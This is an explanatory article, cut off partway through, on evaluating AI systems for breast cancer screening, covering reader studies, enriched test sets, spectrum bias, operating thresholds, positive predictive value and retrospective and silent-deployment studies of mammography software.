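# AI in Breast Cancer Screening: Benchmark Accuracy, Clinical Trials and Benefit in Use

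## How breast screening works and where AI enters it

Breast cancer screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. The X-ray images are called mammograms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 million new cases of breast cancer and 670,000 deaths from it worldwide in 2022. It also cites the main argument for screening, which is the conclusion of an International Agency for Research on Cancer working group that women aged 50 to 69 who were invited to screening had, on average, a 23% lower risk of dying from the disease. England's national programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high as thousands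 more cancers* (2026).

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems for mammography on large archives of past images. The systems score how suspicious each new mammogram looks and often mark the suspicious spots. They have done well on old mammograms with known diagnoses. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe a review of sixteen studies in which AI outperformed radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, in laboratory reading experiments and roughly equalled them on records from ordinary screening. They warn that data on long-term outcomes are lacking.

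Benchmark accuracy is how well a system classifies a fixed set of past cases with known answers. Deployed benefit is the change in outcomes for patients or staff when a clinic uses the system, compared with what would have happened without it. Benchmark accuracy is quick to measure once someone has assembled the cases, but measuring deployed benefit requires live clinics, tens of thousands of women and years of follow-up, so evidence about it came much later.

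### One woman's path through a programme

The National Health Service (NHS) in England first invites women for breast screening between the ages of 50 and 53, then every three years until they turn 71 (*Your guide to NHS breast screening*, 2025). Women can decline, and uptake in England was 70.6% in 2024/25. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour a two-year cycle for women aged 50 to 69.

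A mammographer, the specialist who operates the X-ray machine, takes two images of each breast, one from above and one from the side. The appointment usually lasts less than half an hour, and the result should arrive within two weeks.

AI could change how mammograms are read. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists each examine every mammogram. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman receives a normal result. If they disagree about whether to call her back, the case goes to arbitration, a joint review that decides. Some programmes hold this review, also known as a consensus meeting, for every mammogram that at least one reader found suspicious.

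*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports on 22,673 mammograms, each read by two radiologists. At least one radiologist noticed an abnormality in 6.3% of them, and these went to a consensus conference. The conference recalled about half of these women, 3.1% of the total, and doctors found cancer in 115 of them, or 5.07 per 1,000 women screened. For nearly 94% of the mammograms, neither radiologist found anything that needed discussion. Much of the interest in AI comes from that figure, since experienced readers are scarce.

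Recall means calling a screened woman back for further tests. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* (2026), which applies in England, calls for more imaging, usually mammography and ultrasound, then a clinical examination and, if the findings warrant it, a needle biopsy, which removes a little tissue for the laboratory. A team of specialists reviews every biopsy. The guidance warns that recall causes significant anxiety, particularly as most of these women have had no earlier sign of a breast problem. Most recalled women do not have cancer. In 2023/24, English services referred 68,664 women for further checks and found cancer in 16,677, about 24%, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level as NHS campaign urges millions more to take* (2025). Women with cancer go on to treatment, and nearly all the others are next invited for routine screening three years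 later.

In the United States, only one radiologist typically reads each mammogram. US guidelines conflict on how often to screen. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74 in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024). When another medical body gave similar advice, the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging insisted on annual screening from 40, according to HealthDay's *ACP updates breast cancer screening recommendations* (2026). Women mostly follow the annual schedule. Among those who had a mammogram in the past two years, 75.2% had one in the past year, according to HealthDay's *Many women undergo annual mammography despite biennial screening recommendations* (2025).

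American radiologists also recall far more women. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) analysed 458,175 examinations with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a layered picture of the breast. Radiologists recalled women after 8.3% of these examinations, and 6.9% of the recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. In England about 4% of women are recalled, and roughly one in four of them has cancer. Some of this gap arises because English women are screened every three years, so each appointment can find three years of new tumours, and because American screening includes more women in their forties, who have fewer cancers. Reading practice also matters, since a radiologist reading alone has no colleague to talk them out of a doubtful recall. A European trial in which AI replaces the second radiologist therefore provides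 little direct evidence about screening in a country that uses only one.

### How to score a reader

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not flag. The reader can be a person, a pair of people or software.

Both measures need a rule for deciding who had cancer, called the reference standard. Onega and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram and before her next screening. Following women for two or three years will reveal more cancers after clear mammograms, which makes the same reader appear less sensitive. This makes it hard to compare sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods.

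Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have cancer. A reader with 75% sensitivity flags 60 of the 80 and misses 20. With 92% specificity, the reader also flags 8% of the 9,920 women without cancer, which makes about 794 false alarms. About 854 women therefore get a recall letter, and 60 of them have cancer. The positive predictive value (PPV) of recall, meaning the share of recalled women who have cancer, is 7%.

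Now give the same reader a test set of 500 mammograms with cancer and 500 without.

| | 10,000 women at screening | Test set of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 80 | 500 |
| Without cancer | 9,920 | 500 |
| Cancers flagged | 60 | 375 |
| Cancers missed | 20 | 125 |
| False alarms | about 794 | 40 |
| PPV | 7% | 90% |

The reader is no better in the right-hand column. The whole difference comes from prevalence, the share of women in the set who have cancer, which is 0.8% at screening and 50% in the test. The general formula is:

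PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When prevalence is very low, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so small changes in specificity have a large effect on PPV. If the reader's specificity rose from 92% to 97%, false alarms at screening would drop from 794 to about 298 and the PPV would rise to 17%, even with no additional cancers found. Low prevalence also makes plain percentage accuracy useless here, because somebody who cleared all 10,000 women without looking would be right 99.2% of the time.

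The imaginary reader's accuracy is fairly realistic. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer* (2025), an overview of 28 systematic reviews, reports sensitivities from 55% to 91% and specificities from 84% to 97%. Onega and colleagues found a specificity of 92.2% in American practice, though their sensitivity of 87.4% was higher than the imaginary reader's. The example simplifies by keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed as the reader moves from clinic to test set. In practice they can also shift, because the mix of easy and hard cases changes (spectrum bias).

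An AI system produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, or operating point, above which a score counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Researchers can compare systems without choosing a threshold by using the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen cancer-free case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1.0 means that every cancer case scores higher than every cancer-free case.

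AUC measures how well a system ranks cases, but a clinic must use one threshold, and that choice affects how many cancers are found and how many women are recalled. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, includes a Danish simulation of 257,671 past screenings in which software replaced one of the two radiologists. With the threshold at about 9.57 on a ten-point scale, the combination found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.36% of them. At 9.71, it found 5.13 per 1,000 and recalled 2.71%. Across the cohort, the higher threshold led to roughly 100 fewer cancers found and 1,700 fewer recalls, although the software's AUC was the same.

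Programmes also track the cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened, which was 6 in the worked example. Studies can report this rate early because it doesn't require following up women who screened negative, but it therefore leaves out cancers that readers missed. Those may later be diagnosed as interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next scheduled one. Some interval cancers were already visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew afterwards.

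A rising detection rate can also include overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death in the woman's lifetime. *Your guide to NHS breast screening* calls this the main risk of screening, because doctors cannot always predict which cancers will become dangerous and so offer treatment for all of them. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may or may not become invasive. In Onega and colleagues' data, DCIS made up 21.5% of the cancers that American radiologists found with tomosynthesis. According to the USPSTF, nobody knows what proportion of DCIS is overdiagnosed.

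### Four roles for AI

Sossavi and colleagues group the ways of using AI by how much of the screening decision depends on its score. Eleven of their 13 studies simulated AI use on past screenings or compared periods before and after adoption, so the figures below mostly show how each arrangement would perform in theory.

The most cautious arrangement uses AI to support the radiologist. The software displays its marks and score on the screen during the ordinary reading, and the radiologist decides. Every mammogram still gets as many human readings as before, so any gain has to come from radiologists noticing more or working faster, which depends on how they respond to the marks.

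A larger change is to replace one of the two radiologists with AI. If the AI result conflicts with the remaining radiologist's reading, the case goes to arbitration. This halves the number of initial human readings but can increase arbitration. In two large simulations, arbitration rose by about 270% and 305%, because the software and the radiologist disagreed far more often than two radiologists do. However, in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in live clinics, arbitration fell by 21%. A programme could instead skip arbitration and recall every woman whom either reader flags. In a German simulation, this rule gave a recall rate of up to 25%, compared with 13% with two radiologists.

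With triage, the AI score determines how many people read a mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which used a scale of 1 to 10, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. This reduced the total number of readings by 44%. Radiologists still decided whom to recall.

The boldest use of AI is to remove low-risk mammograms from human reading. The programme sets a low threshold and automatically clears every woman who scores below it. In a simulation on 14,772 tomosynthesis examinations from Malmö in Sweden, this cut the number of readings by about half. Recalls fell from 532 to 415, and cancers found fell from 127 to 121. Whether 117 fewer recalls and half the reading work justify finding six fewer cancers depends on values as much as on accuracy, so it can't be settled by AUC. Some versions also automatically recall the highest-scoring women, so radiologists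 read only the examinations with scores in between.

Official advice on these uses of AI is mixed. The European Commission panel suggests adding AI support to double reading and suggests against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low in both cases. Bertolaccini and colleagues report that an Italian panel adopted both recommendations and added a third in favour of triage. Triage, however, leaves many mammograms with one human reader. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, treat AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may always overrule. That position is hard to reconcile with automatic clearance, where no radiologist looks at the images.

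### From a correct score to a better outcome

For a woman to benefit from a high score on a mammogram that contains a cancer, the score must exceed the operating point so that the system flags the mammogram. A radiologist or an arbitration meeting must then accept the flag and recall her. She must attend, and the assessment clinic must find and diagnose the tumour. Treatment must start earlier than it otherwise would have, and the earlier start must improve her survival or health, or allow gentler treatment. A benchmark measures only how well the scores match the known answers.

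The steps after the first reading do sometimes fail. In the cohort of 22,673 mammograms, 15 women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a screening that ended in an all-clear. Radiologists had originally recalled five of them for further tests, but apparently no diagnosis followed at the time, so a more accurate first reading might not have helped those five.

Treatment matters as much as screening. In the United States, 84.5% of Black women report having had a mammogram in the past two years, compared with 78% of women overall, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force. Yet Black women are about 40% more likely to die of breast cancer than White women. More aggressive tumour types account for part of this difference. The Task Force also points to delays and inadequacies in diagnosis and treatment after screening, and stresses that women benefit from screening only if they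 get proper follow-up and effective care.

Even when screening works as intended, most detections do not save a life. Bertolaccini and colleagues cite estimates for 1,000 women screened repeatedly. Of the 71 diagnosed with breast cancer, 8 survive because of screening, 47 would have survived without it, 12 die of the disease and 4 are overdiagnosed. Another 200 women are recalled or have a biopsy for something benign. Some of the 47 may still benefit, since earlier diagnosis can allow gentler treatment. An additional cancer found by an AI system could belong to any of the four groups of diagnosed women, and the system's score for the mammogram does not show which.

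## Reader studies and test sets rich in cancers

Much of the early evidence that AI could match radiologists came from reader studies. In these laboratory experiments, radiologists interpret a chosen set of past mammograms, with or without AI, and researchers compare their answers with the known diagnoses. Reader studies are fast and fairly cheap, and they can show that a system deserves further testing, but they are much less useful for predicting what happens once a screening programme starts using it.

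### How a reader study works

The standard reader study is the multi-reader, multi-case study. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical one, published by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in 2019. Rodriguez-Ruiz's team collected mammograms from 240 women, half from an American centre and half from a German one. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 100 of the women. In the other 140, a biopsy or at least a year of follow-up had found no cancer.

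Fourteen American radiologists then read all 240 cases twice, once alone and once with Transpara, a commercial AI system that showed its suspicion rating for any area the radiologist clicked on. The radiologists graded each case on the standard American scale, and the researchers counted a grade of 3 or more as a recall.

The researchers then compared the radiologists' average AUC with and without AI. The statistics have to allow for chance in the selection of both radiologists and cases. Another fourteen radiologists would have done a little better or worse, and so would the same fourteen reading exams from another 240 women. Such a study therefore needs many readers as well as many cases.

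Schiaffino and colleagues report that the average AUC rose from 0.87 without AI to 0.89 with it. Sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, while reading time barely changed (146 seconds per case without AI, 149 with it). The effect was much larger in some cases. Four of the 14 radiologists recalled a 71-year-old woman with invasive cancer when they read alone, and 11 did with AI. For a 62-year-old woman without cancer, AI support cut the number of radiologists who recalled her from 12 to seven.

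Each radiologist reads every case with and without AI, so a strict reader or a difficult image affects both sides of the comparison equally. The order of the readings can still matter. In a 2019 experiment by Watanabe and colleagues, seven radiologists read images from 122 women, first without AI and then with it. Sensitivity rose by 11 percentage points, but some of that gain may have come from taking a second look.

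Researchers can also use the design to test software alone, by having it score the same cases once and comparing its AUC with the radiologists' average.

Reader studies nearly always use an enriched test set, which has a far higher share of cancers than real screening, because a set with the real share would take too long to read. If 0.8% of screened women have cancer, an unenriched set with 100 cancers needs 12,500 mammograms. At 146 seconds per mammogram, each radiologist would need about 500 hours to read them all once. The 240 cases in the Transpara experiment took each radiologist about ten hours.

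The efficiency of these studies appeals to developers, who get results before any clinic has to change its routine, and regulators have accepted such studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of the mammography AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The review found that clearance rests mostly on retrospective reader studies, with little evidence from prospective clinical outcomes.

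### Early successes and the 2021 review

In a second 2019 paper, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared Transpara, working alone, with 101 radiologists, using 2,652 examinations from nine earlier reader-study datasets. The software's AUC was 0.840, and the radiologists' average was 0.814. Transpara did better than 61% of the radiologists, even though it had no access to the women's earlier mammograms.

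The following year McKinney and colleagues published results in *Nature* for a system built at Google Health. In a reader study with six radiologists, its AUC was 0.115 higher than the average radiologist's. They also ran it on past mammograms from 3,097 American women and compared it with the original radiologists' decisions. According to Freeman and colleagues, the system's sensitivity was 56% against 48% for the radiologists, and its specificity was 84% against 81%. In a simulation of British double reading, the system cut the second reader's workload by 88%, and accuracy was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance (non-inferior).

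A sensitivity of 48% is very low for practising radiologists. Onega and colleagues found 87.4% in routine American screening. One likely reason for the gap is that McKinney and colleagues counted any cancer diagnosed within 27 months of the mammogram, while Onega and colleagues counted only those diagnosed within 12. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram. McKinney and colleagues' sample was also enriched, with cancer in 22% of the women. Comparing the software with the radiologists can still be informative because both read the same cases, but their results don't show how either would perform in an ordinary clinic.

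The UK National Screening Committee commissioned Freeman and colleagues to review the evidence for using AI in breast screening. They found 12 studies covering 131,822 women and concluded that the evidence was not good enough to support its use. None of the studies had measured accuracy prospectively in a working programme. In all five small laboratory studies, which included 1,086 women in total, AI was more accurate than a single radiologist. In three larger studies that compared AI with radiologists' original decisions in practice, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the joint decision of two.

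The count of 34 out of 36 is weak evidence about commercial products, because 31 of the systems were entries in one competition, the DREAM challenge, and were tested on a single Swedish dataset. The winning entry was still much less accurate than the first radiologist. On 68,008 consecutive women, with its threshold set to match the radiologist's sensitivity, its specificity was 88%, against 96.7% for the radiologist. It raised about 12 false alarms per 100 women without cancer, compared with about three for the radiologist.

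Another of the three studies, by Salim and colleagues, is more useful to a buyer because it tested three commercial systems on the same 8,805 Swedish women. With specificity set at the first radiologist's level of about 96.6%, the best system found 81.9% of the cancers, the radiologist found 77.4%, and the other two systems found about 67%. The best system found 15 percentage points more of the cancers at this specificity than one of the others, although their AUCs were close, at 0.956 and 0.922. The choice of product therefore matters, but a programme could not use the study to make that choice because the researchers did not name the manufacturers.

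The evidence has improved since 2021. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025) reviews 31 studies covering more than two million examinations, and includes randomised evidence. Studies have also become better at establishing who had cancer. Freeman and colleagues judged 11 of their 12 studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias on this point, whereas Ciurescu and colleagues rated 81% of their 26 studies as low risk. But only four of those 26 were prospective or randomised, and the 2025 review still lists reliance on datasets enriched with cancers as a concern.

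Laboratory comparisons have also grown larger. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial system with 1,258 trained readers on 1,200 mammograms from the NHS programme. It scored the answers both by breast and by the location of each suspicious spot. Scoring by breast alone gives full credit to a system that marks harmless tissue in a breast that has cancer elsewhere. More readers and finer scoring make the measurement more precise, but they don't solve several older problems.

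### Spectrum bias

Spectrum bias, the best known of these problems, is decades older than mammography AI. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein's *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* examined why many tests introduced with optimism had proved valueless. One cause was the choice of patients. Almost any method can tell people with advanced disease from healthy volunteers, but it may fail on the patients doctors need it for, who have early disease or another condition that looks similar.

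The effect can be very large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for detecting ruptured silicone breast implants. Measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients who already had symptoms.

Enriched sets are prone to this because researchers select cases with and without cancer separately. A University of California, San Francisco course text, *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, warns that such sampling tends to select people whose disease status is more clear-cut than in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) adds that a test developed where disease is common will typically show lower sensitivity and higher specificity when used in a population where disease is rare. If that pattern holds, an AI system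 tuned on an enriched set would miss more cancers in a screening programme than its makers expected, but raise false alarms in a smaller share of healthy women.

Mammography researchers have often made their test sets harder on purpose. In two of the reader studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, including the 14-radiologist Transpara experiment, a radiologist first removed images with obvious signs of cancer. Watanabe and colleagues went further and used only cancers that radiologists had originally missed. Leaving out the easy cancers that are part of every real screening round could lower measured sensitivity. A test set is called "enriched" if cancers are common in it, whether they are easy or hard to see.

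### Radiologists in the laboratory

Besides spectrum bias, which concerns the images, two problems concern the radiologists who read them, and both affect their results in any comparison with software.

In Freeman and colleagues' review, the share of cases with cancer in the enriched test sets ranged from 7.4% to 73.8%. In a clinic, a radiologist may read more than a hundred mammograms for each cancer. In the laboratory, the same radiologist soon notices that cancer is much more common, and may reasonably become quicker to call an unclear shadow suspicious. This prevalence effect should increase both the number of cancers caught and false alarms, but Freeman and colleagues list its size as unknown.

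The "laboratory effect" would exist even with a realistic share of cancers, because a false alarm or missed cancer in an experiment has no consequences for a patient. Freeman and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists do read differently under these conditions. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, a 2022 reader study, acknowledges that laboratory readings like its own cannot represent how well radiologists perform in their usual work, or how much they differ from one another there. Studies of AI as a reading aid have an additional weakness, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, may be stronger or weaker in a busy clinic than in an experiment.

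The reported specificities suggest that the combined effect is large. American radiologists reading without AI averaged 77% specificity in the Transpara experiment, 72.5% in a study by Pacilè and colleagues, and 66.9% in one by Lotter and colleagues. Onega and colleagues found 92.2% in routine American screening. The difficult images in these sets must explain part of the gap, but the studies don't show how much is due to them and how much to the change in behaviour.

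Software gives a mammogram the same score whatever other cases are in the test set. If reading in a laboratory makes radiologists less accurate, the software will look better by comparison.

Lotter and colleagues compared an AI system with five radiologists in a study of 285 women. At the radiologists' specificity of 66.9%, the system found 96.2% of the cancers and the radiologists found 82.0%. No screening programme could operate at that specificity, because screening 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer, would produce about 3,280 false alarms. The system may also be better than radiologists at a realistic specificity, such as 92% or 97%, but this result does not establish that.

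### Thresholds chosen on the test data

If researchers choose an AI system's operating point after seeing which test cases have cancer, they can pick the value that happens to work best on those cases. The best value for another sample would be slightly different, so accuracy will usually be lower in new women.

This problem can arise in any test set, enriched or not. Sossavi and colleagues identify one example in their review, a Turkish study of 18,421 screening examinations. Its researchers chose a threshold score of 30.44 because it maximised the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) on the same mammograms they then used to report accuracy. Ciurescu and colleagues found this practice in two of the nine studies from which they could reconstruct both sensitivity and specificity.

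Three of the nine used a more defensible method, setting the software's threshold so that its specificity equalled the radiologists' and then comparing sensitivities. This is a fair way to compare two readers on the same images, but it relies on the radiologists' results from that test, which a clinic would not have when choosing its own threshold.

An analysis of Transpara on 199 Dutch examinations used the same method. At a threshold of 8.26 out of 10, the software found 80% of the cancers, while nine radiologists found 77% on average. The set had only 79 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for the three-point difference was wide, from about 6 points in the radiologists' favour to nearly 13 in the software's.

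Fixing the threshold in advance removes the temptation to tune it. In 2021 Freeman and colleagues found only one study that had used a prespecified threshold built into the AI system. But a preset threshold can still be wrong for a particular clinic. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British regional programme that applied a manufacturer's preset threshold and got a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration brought the rate down to 13.0%. After a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment, the recall rate roughly tripled, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

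### Do enriched sets inflate accuracy?

Ciurescu and colleagues found no significant difference in AI accuracy between enriched sets and consecutive women from ordinary screening, although these problems would be expected to raise scores on enriched sets. The pooled AUC was 0.891 in five studies with enriched samples and 0.889 in nine with consecutive samples (p = 0.94). The result surprised them, and they withdrew their earlier explanation that mixing the two designs had caused the differences between studies.

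This is less surprising given that AUC compares cases in pairs, so adding more cancers of the same kind doesn't change it. Only a change in the kind of cases can. Some researchers have filled their test sets with clear-cut cancers and others with cancers that radiologists missed, and the effects on AUC may roughly cancel out across studies.

A p-value of 0.94 does not rule out a real difference between the two groups of studies. The confidence interval for the enriched studies runs from 0.831 to 0.932, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. The two groups also used different AI systems in different countries. Testing one system on both kinds of data is more informative. Schiaffino and colleagues report an example from breast MRI, where a model's AUC fell from 0.84 on a balanced dataset to 0.72 on data resembling real screening. This MRI result doesn't overturn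 the mammography finding, but it shows that such a drop can happen.

Ciurescu and colleagues compared the AI systems' own AUCs. They did not test whether enriched reader studies exaggerate AI's advantage over radiologists, but there is some reason to think that such studies do. In the review of sixteen studies that Schiaffino and colleagues describe, AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 in reader studies of standard mammograms, compared with 0.81 for radiologists, but this lead disappeared on records of consecutive screenings. This is what one would expect if laboratory conditions lower radiologists' performance but do not affect the software's.

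Past screening records can also be biased, sometimes in the radiologists' favour. Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned against letting the test result influence the final diagnosis. The original radiologists decided who had a biopsy, so a cancer they spotted was likely to be confirmed. A cancer that only the AI system would have flagged might stay undetected until after follow-up ended, and would then count as a false alarm by the system. Among the consecutive cohorts that Ciurescu and colleagues pooled, radiologists had a higher AUC than AI in an Australian study (0.930 against 0.830) and a lower one in a Korean study (0.740 against 0.800).

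Even if enrichment does not affect AUC, results from an enriched set are a poor guide to performance in a clinic. Ciurescu and colleagues keep their concern about applicability for this reason, and they advise readers to give more weight to sensitivity and specificity than to AUC. But a small enriched set cannot measure specificity precisely enough to predict how many women a programme would recall.

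The Transpara experiment included 140 cancer-free women. If a system's measured specificity on a set of that size is 97%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points either way. Among 10,000 screened women, that means an expected 298 false alarms, give or take about 280. A study of that size therefore cannot show whether the system would raise hardly any false alarms or nearly twice the expected number.

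### What a pooled AUC tells a programme

Across all 14 studies, with 1,214,885 examinations, Ciurescu and colleagues put the average AUC of AI working alone at 0.890, with a 95% confidence interval for that average of 0.858 to 0.915. A programme considering buying a system needs the prediction interval, which estimates where the AUC would fall in one new setting and runs from 0.731 to 0.960.

The calculation uses the log-odds of the AUC, ln[AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)], so that the interval cannot go above 1:

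prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average and shrinks as studies accumulate. τ² is the variance between the studies' true results, and t is a multiplier of about 2.18 for 14 studies. On this scale the average is 2.09, τ² is 0.233 and SE is about 0.13. The interval is therefore 1.00 to 3.18, which converts back to AUCs of 0.731 and 0.960. About 93% of the variance under the square root comes from τ², so even with unlimited further studies, the interval would still run from an AUC of roughly 0.76 to 0.95 if τ² stayed the same.

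At the top of the interval, a system scores a mammogram with cancer higher than one without it in 96 of 100 random pairs. At the bottom it does so in 73, well below the 81.4 that the 101 radiologists averaged in 2019. A buyer who knows only that a product uses deep learning (which learns image features from examples) to read mammograms has to allow for either level of accuracy.

Knowing the product and the setting should narrow this range, but the studies help only a little. Four European cohorts agreed closely, with a pooled AUC of 0.928, while six studies from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.840. Ciurescu and colleagues advise European programmes against expecting the higher figure, because three of the four European studies tested systems developed on European data, and nobody can tell whether the advantage comes from the region, the product or the way the programme reads mammograms.

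A buyer also cannot assume that newer studies tested better software. Ciurescu and colleagues found no link between year of publication and AUC from 2019 to 2025, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of nearly 0.02 a year. Published studies also lag behind the products on sale. The women in these 26 studies had their mammograms between 2004 and 2023, and manufacturers have released new versions since.

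Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of the pooled AUC as very low. They did not search several major databases, and their first pass through the records missed six of the 24 eligible studies, which they later found through a second procedure and citation searches. The pooled AUC is not a reliable forecast for any one clinic. They recommend that a programme test the exact version of the AI it intends to buy on its own population and equipment before using it. Most programmes already have the past mammograms needed to begin.

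## AI run on past screening records and silently in live clinics

In a retrospective cohort study, researchers run an AI system on a screening programme's stored mammograms, taken from all the women screened in some period or a random sample of them. They then compare its decisions with those the radiologists made at the time and with any cancers diagnosed since. This design avoids two weaknesses of reader studies, because cancers are about as rare as in real screening and the radiologists made their decisions during ordinary work.

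Studies that run AI on past screening records can be very large because nobody has to read the mammograms again. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, used more than a million examinations from Norway. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* draws on 1,193,197 examinations of 453,104 German women.

The next step is silent deployment, in which the software scores new mammograms as they arrive but the radiologists never see its output. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography AI both on past records and in silent deployment. This version was a successor to the system McKinney and colleagues had tested. It performed well on past records, but its first weeks in live clinics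 went less smoothly.

### Replaying 115,973 screenings

Kelly and colleagues selected 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each of five NHS screening services. Most had attended in 2015 or 2016. A woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening even if it was a little late.

The researchers adjusted the cohort they drew from the archive. They replaced most women who had no later screening with similar women who did, to make sure that those counted as cancer-free were. They also added interval cancers to match the rate in national records, because local databases had missed some. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements may have removed some disadvantaged women who struggle to attend regularly. After exclusions, 115,973 women remained, of whom 2,001 had cancer.

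The AI system flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% versus 95.2%. Per 10,000 women, the AI system flagged about 100 more than the first radiologist, and about 18 of those extra women had cancer or developed it during follow-up.

The study's formal test for specificity was easy to pass. Its non-inferiority margin was five percentage points, so an AI that raised false alarms in nearly 10% of cancer-free women, twice the radiologist's 4.8%, would still have come close to passing. The AI's actual rate was 5.7%, about a fifth higher than the radiologist's.

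The software did best with women attending for the first time. It flagged 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first radiologist, and found at least as many cancers. A likely reason is that radiologists normally have the advantage of comparing a mammogram with earlier ones, which the software cannot do, but at a first screening there are none to compare.

### Why the same system scores 54% or 91%

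The sensitivity of 54% is low compared with most other studies, but the same system at the same threshold had a sensitivity of 91.3% when Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers that the programme had found at the original screening. The table shows how the two figures are related. Its middle column is calculated from the published percentages.

| When doctors found the cancer | Women | Flagged by AI | Sensitivity |
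|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | about 800 | 91.3% |
| Later, within 39 months | 1,125 | about 282 | about 25% |
| Total | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54.1% |

More than half of the 2,001 cancers were found only later, as interval cancers or at the next screening. Some would have been invisible on the first mammogram, so including them lowers every reader's sensitivity.

Leaving them out creates a different problem, because a cancer is found at screening only if a radiologist flags it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a companion study at two London services, reports that at least one of the two original readers had flagged each screen-detected cancer, which is true by definition. Software can at best equal the pair on these cancers, and it gets no credit for finding cancers that both readers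 missed.

The length of follow-up can therefore affect whether radiologists or AI appear to perform better. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI systems with Swedish double reading. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% when measured over 12 months, 73% over 24, 54% over 36 and 33% over 48. They outperformed all three systems at 12 and 24 months, but the systems matched them at 36.

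Schurz and colleagues argue that short follow-up probably explains why Freeman and colleagues found 34 of 36 AI systems less accurate than a single radiologist. It may well explain part of that result, but long follow-up can overstate the software's accuracy, because a flag then counts as correct even if it was unrelated to the tumour that appeared two years later.

The Google system flagged 5.7% of women who stayed free of cancer. At that rate, chance alone would account for about 64 flags among the 1,125 women diagnosed later, and the system flagged about 282. But among the flagged women whose cancers appeared at the next screening, it had marked the right spot in only 53.1%. For the others, an assessment clinic that examined the marked area might have found nothing.

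### Women flagged only by the AI

Past records cannot show what would have happened to a woman if the AI had been in use. Suppose that in 2016 two radiologists cleared a woman whose mammogram the software now flags. Nobody recalled her, so she had no ultrasound or biopsy, and nobody knows what those tests would have found.

When AI flags a woman in past screening records who had no biopsy at the time, researchers have to judge the flag by her later history. They count it as correct if she developed cancer within the follow-up period, although a biopsy at the time of the screening might have been negative. Otherwise they count it as a false alarm, even though a biopsy might have found a slow-growing cancer. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, which covers 275,900 mammograms, shows some of this uncertainty by counting women with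 unconfirmed outcomes separately.

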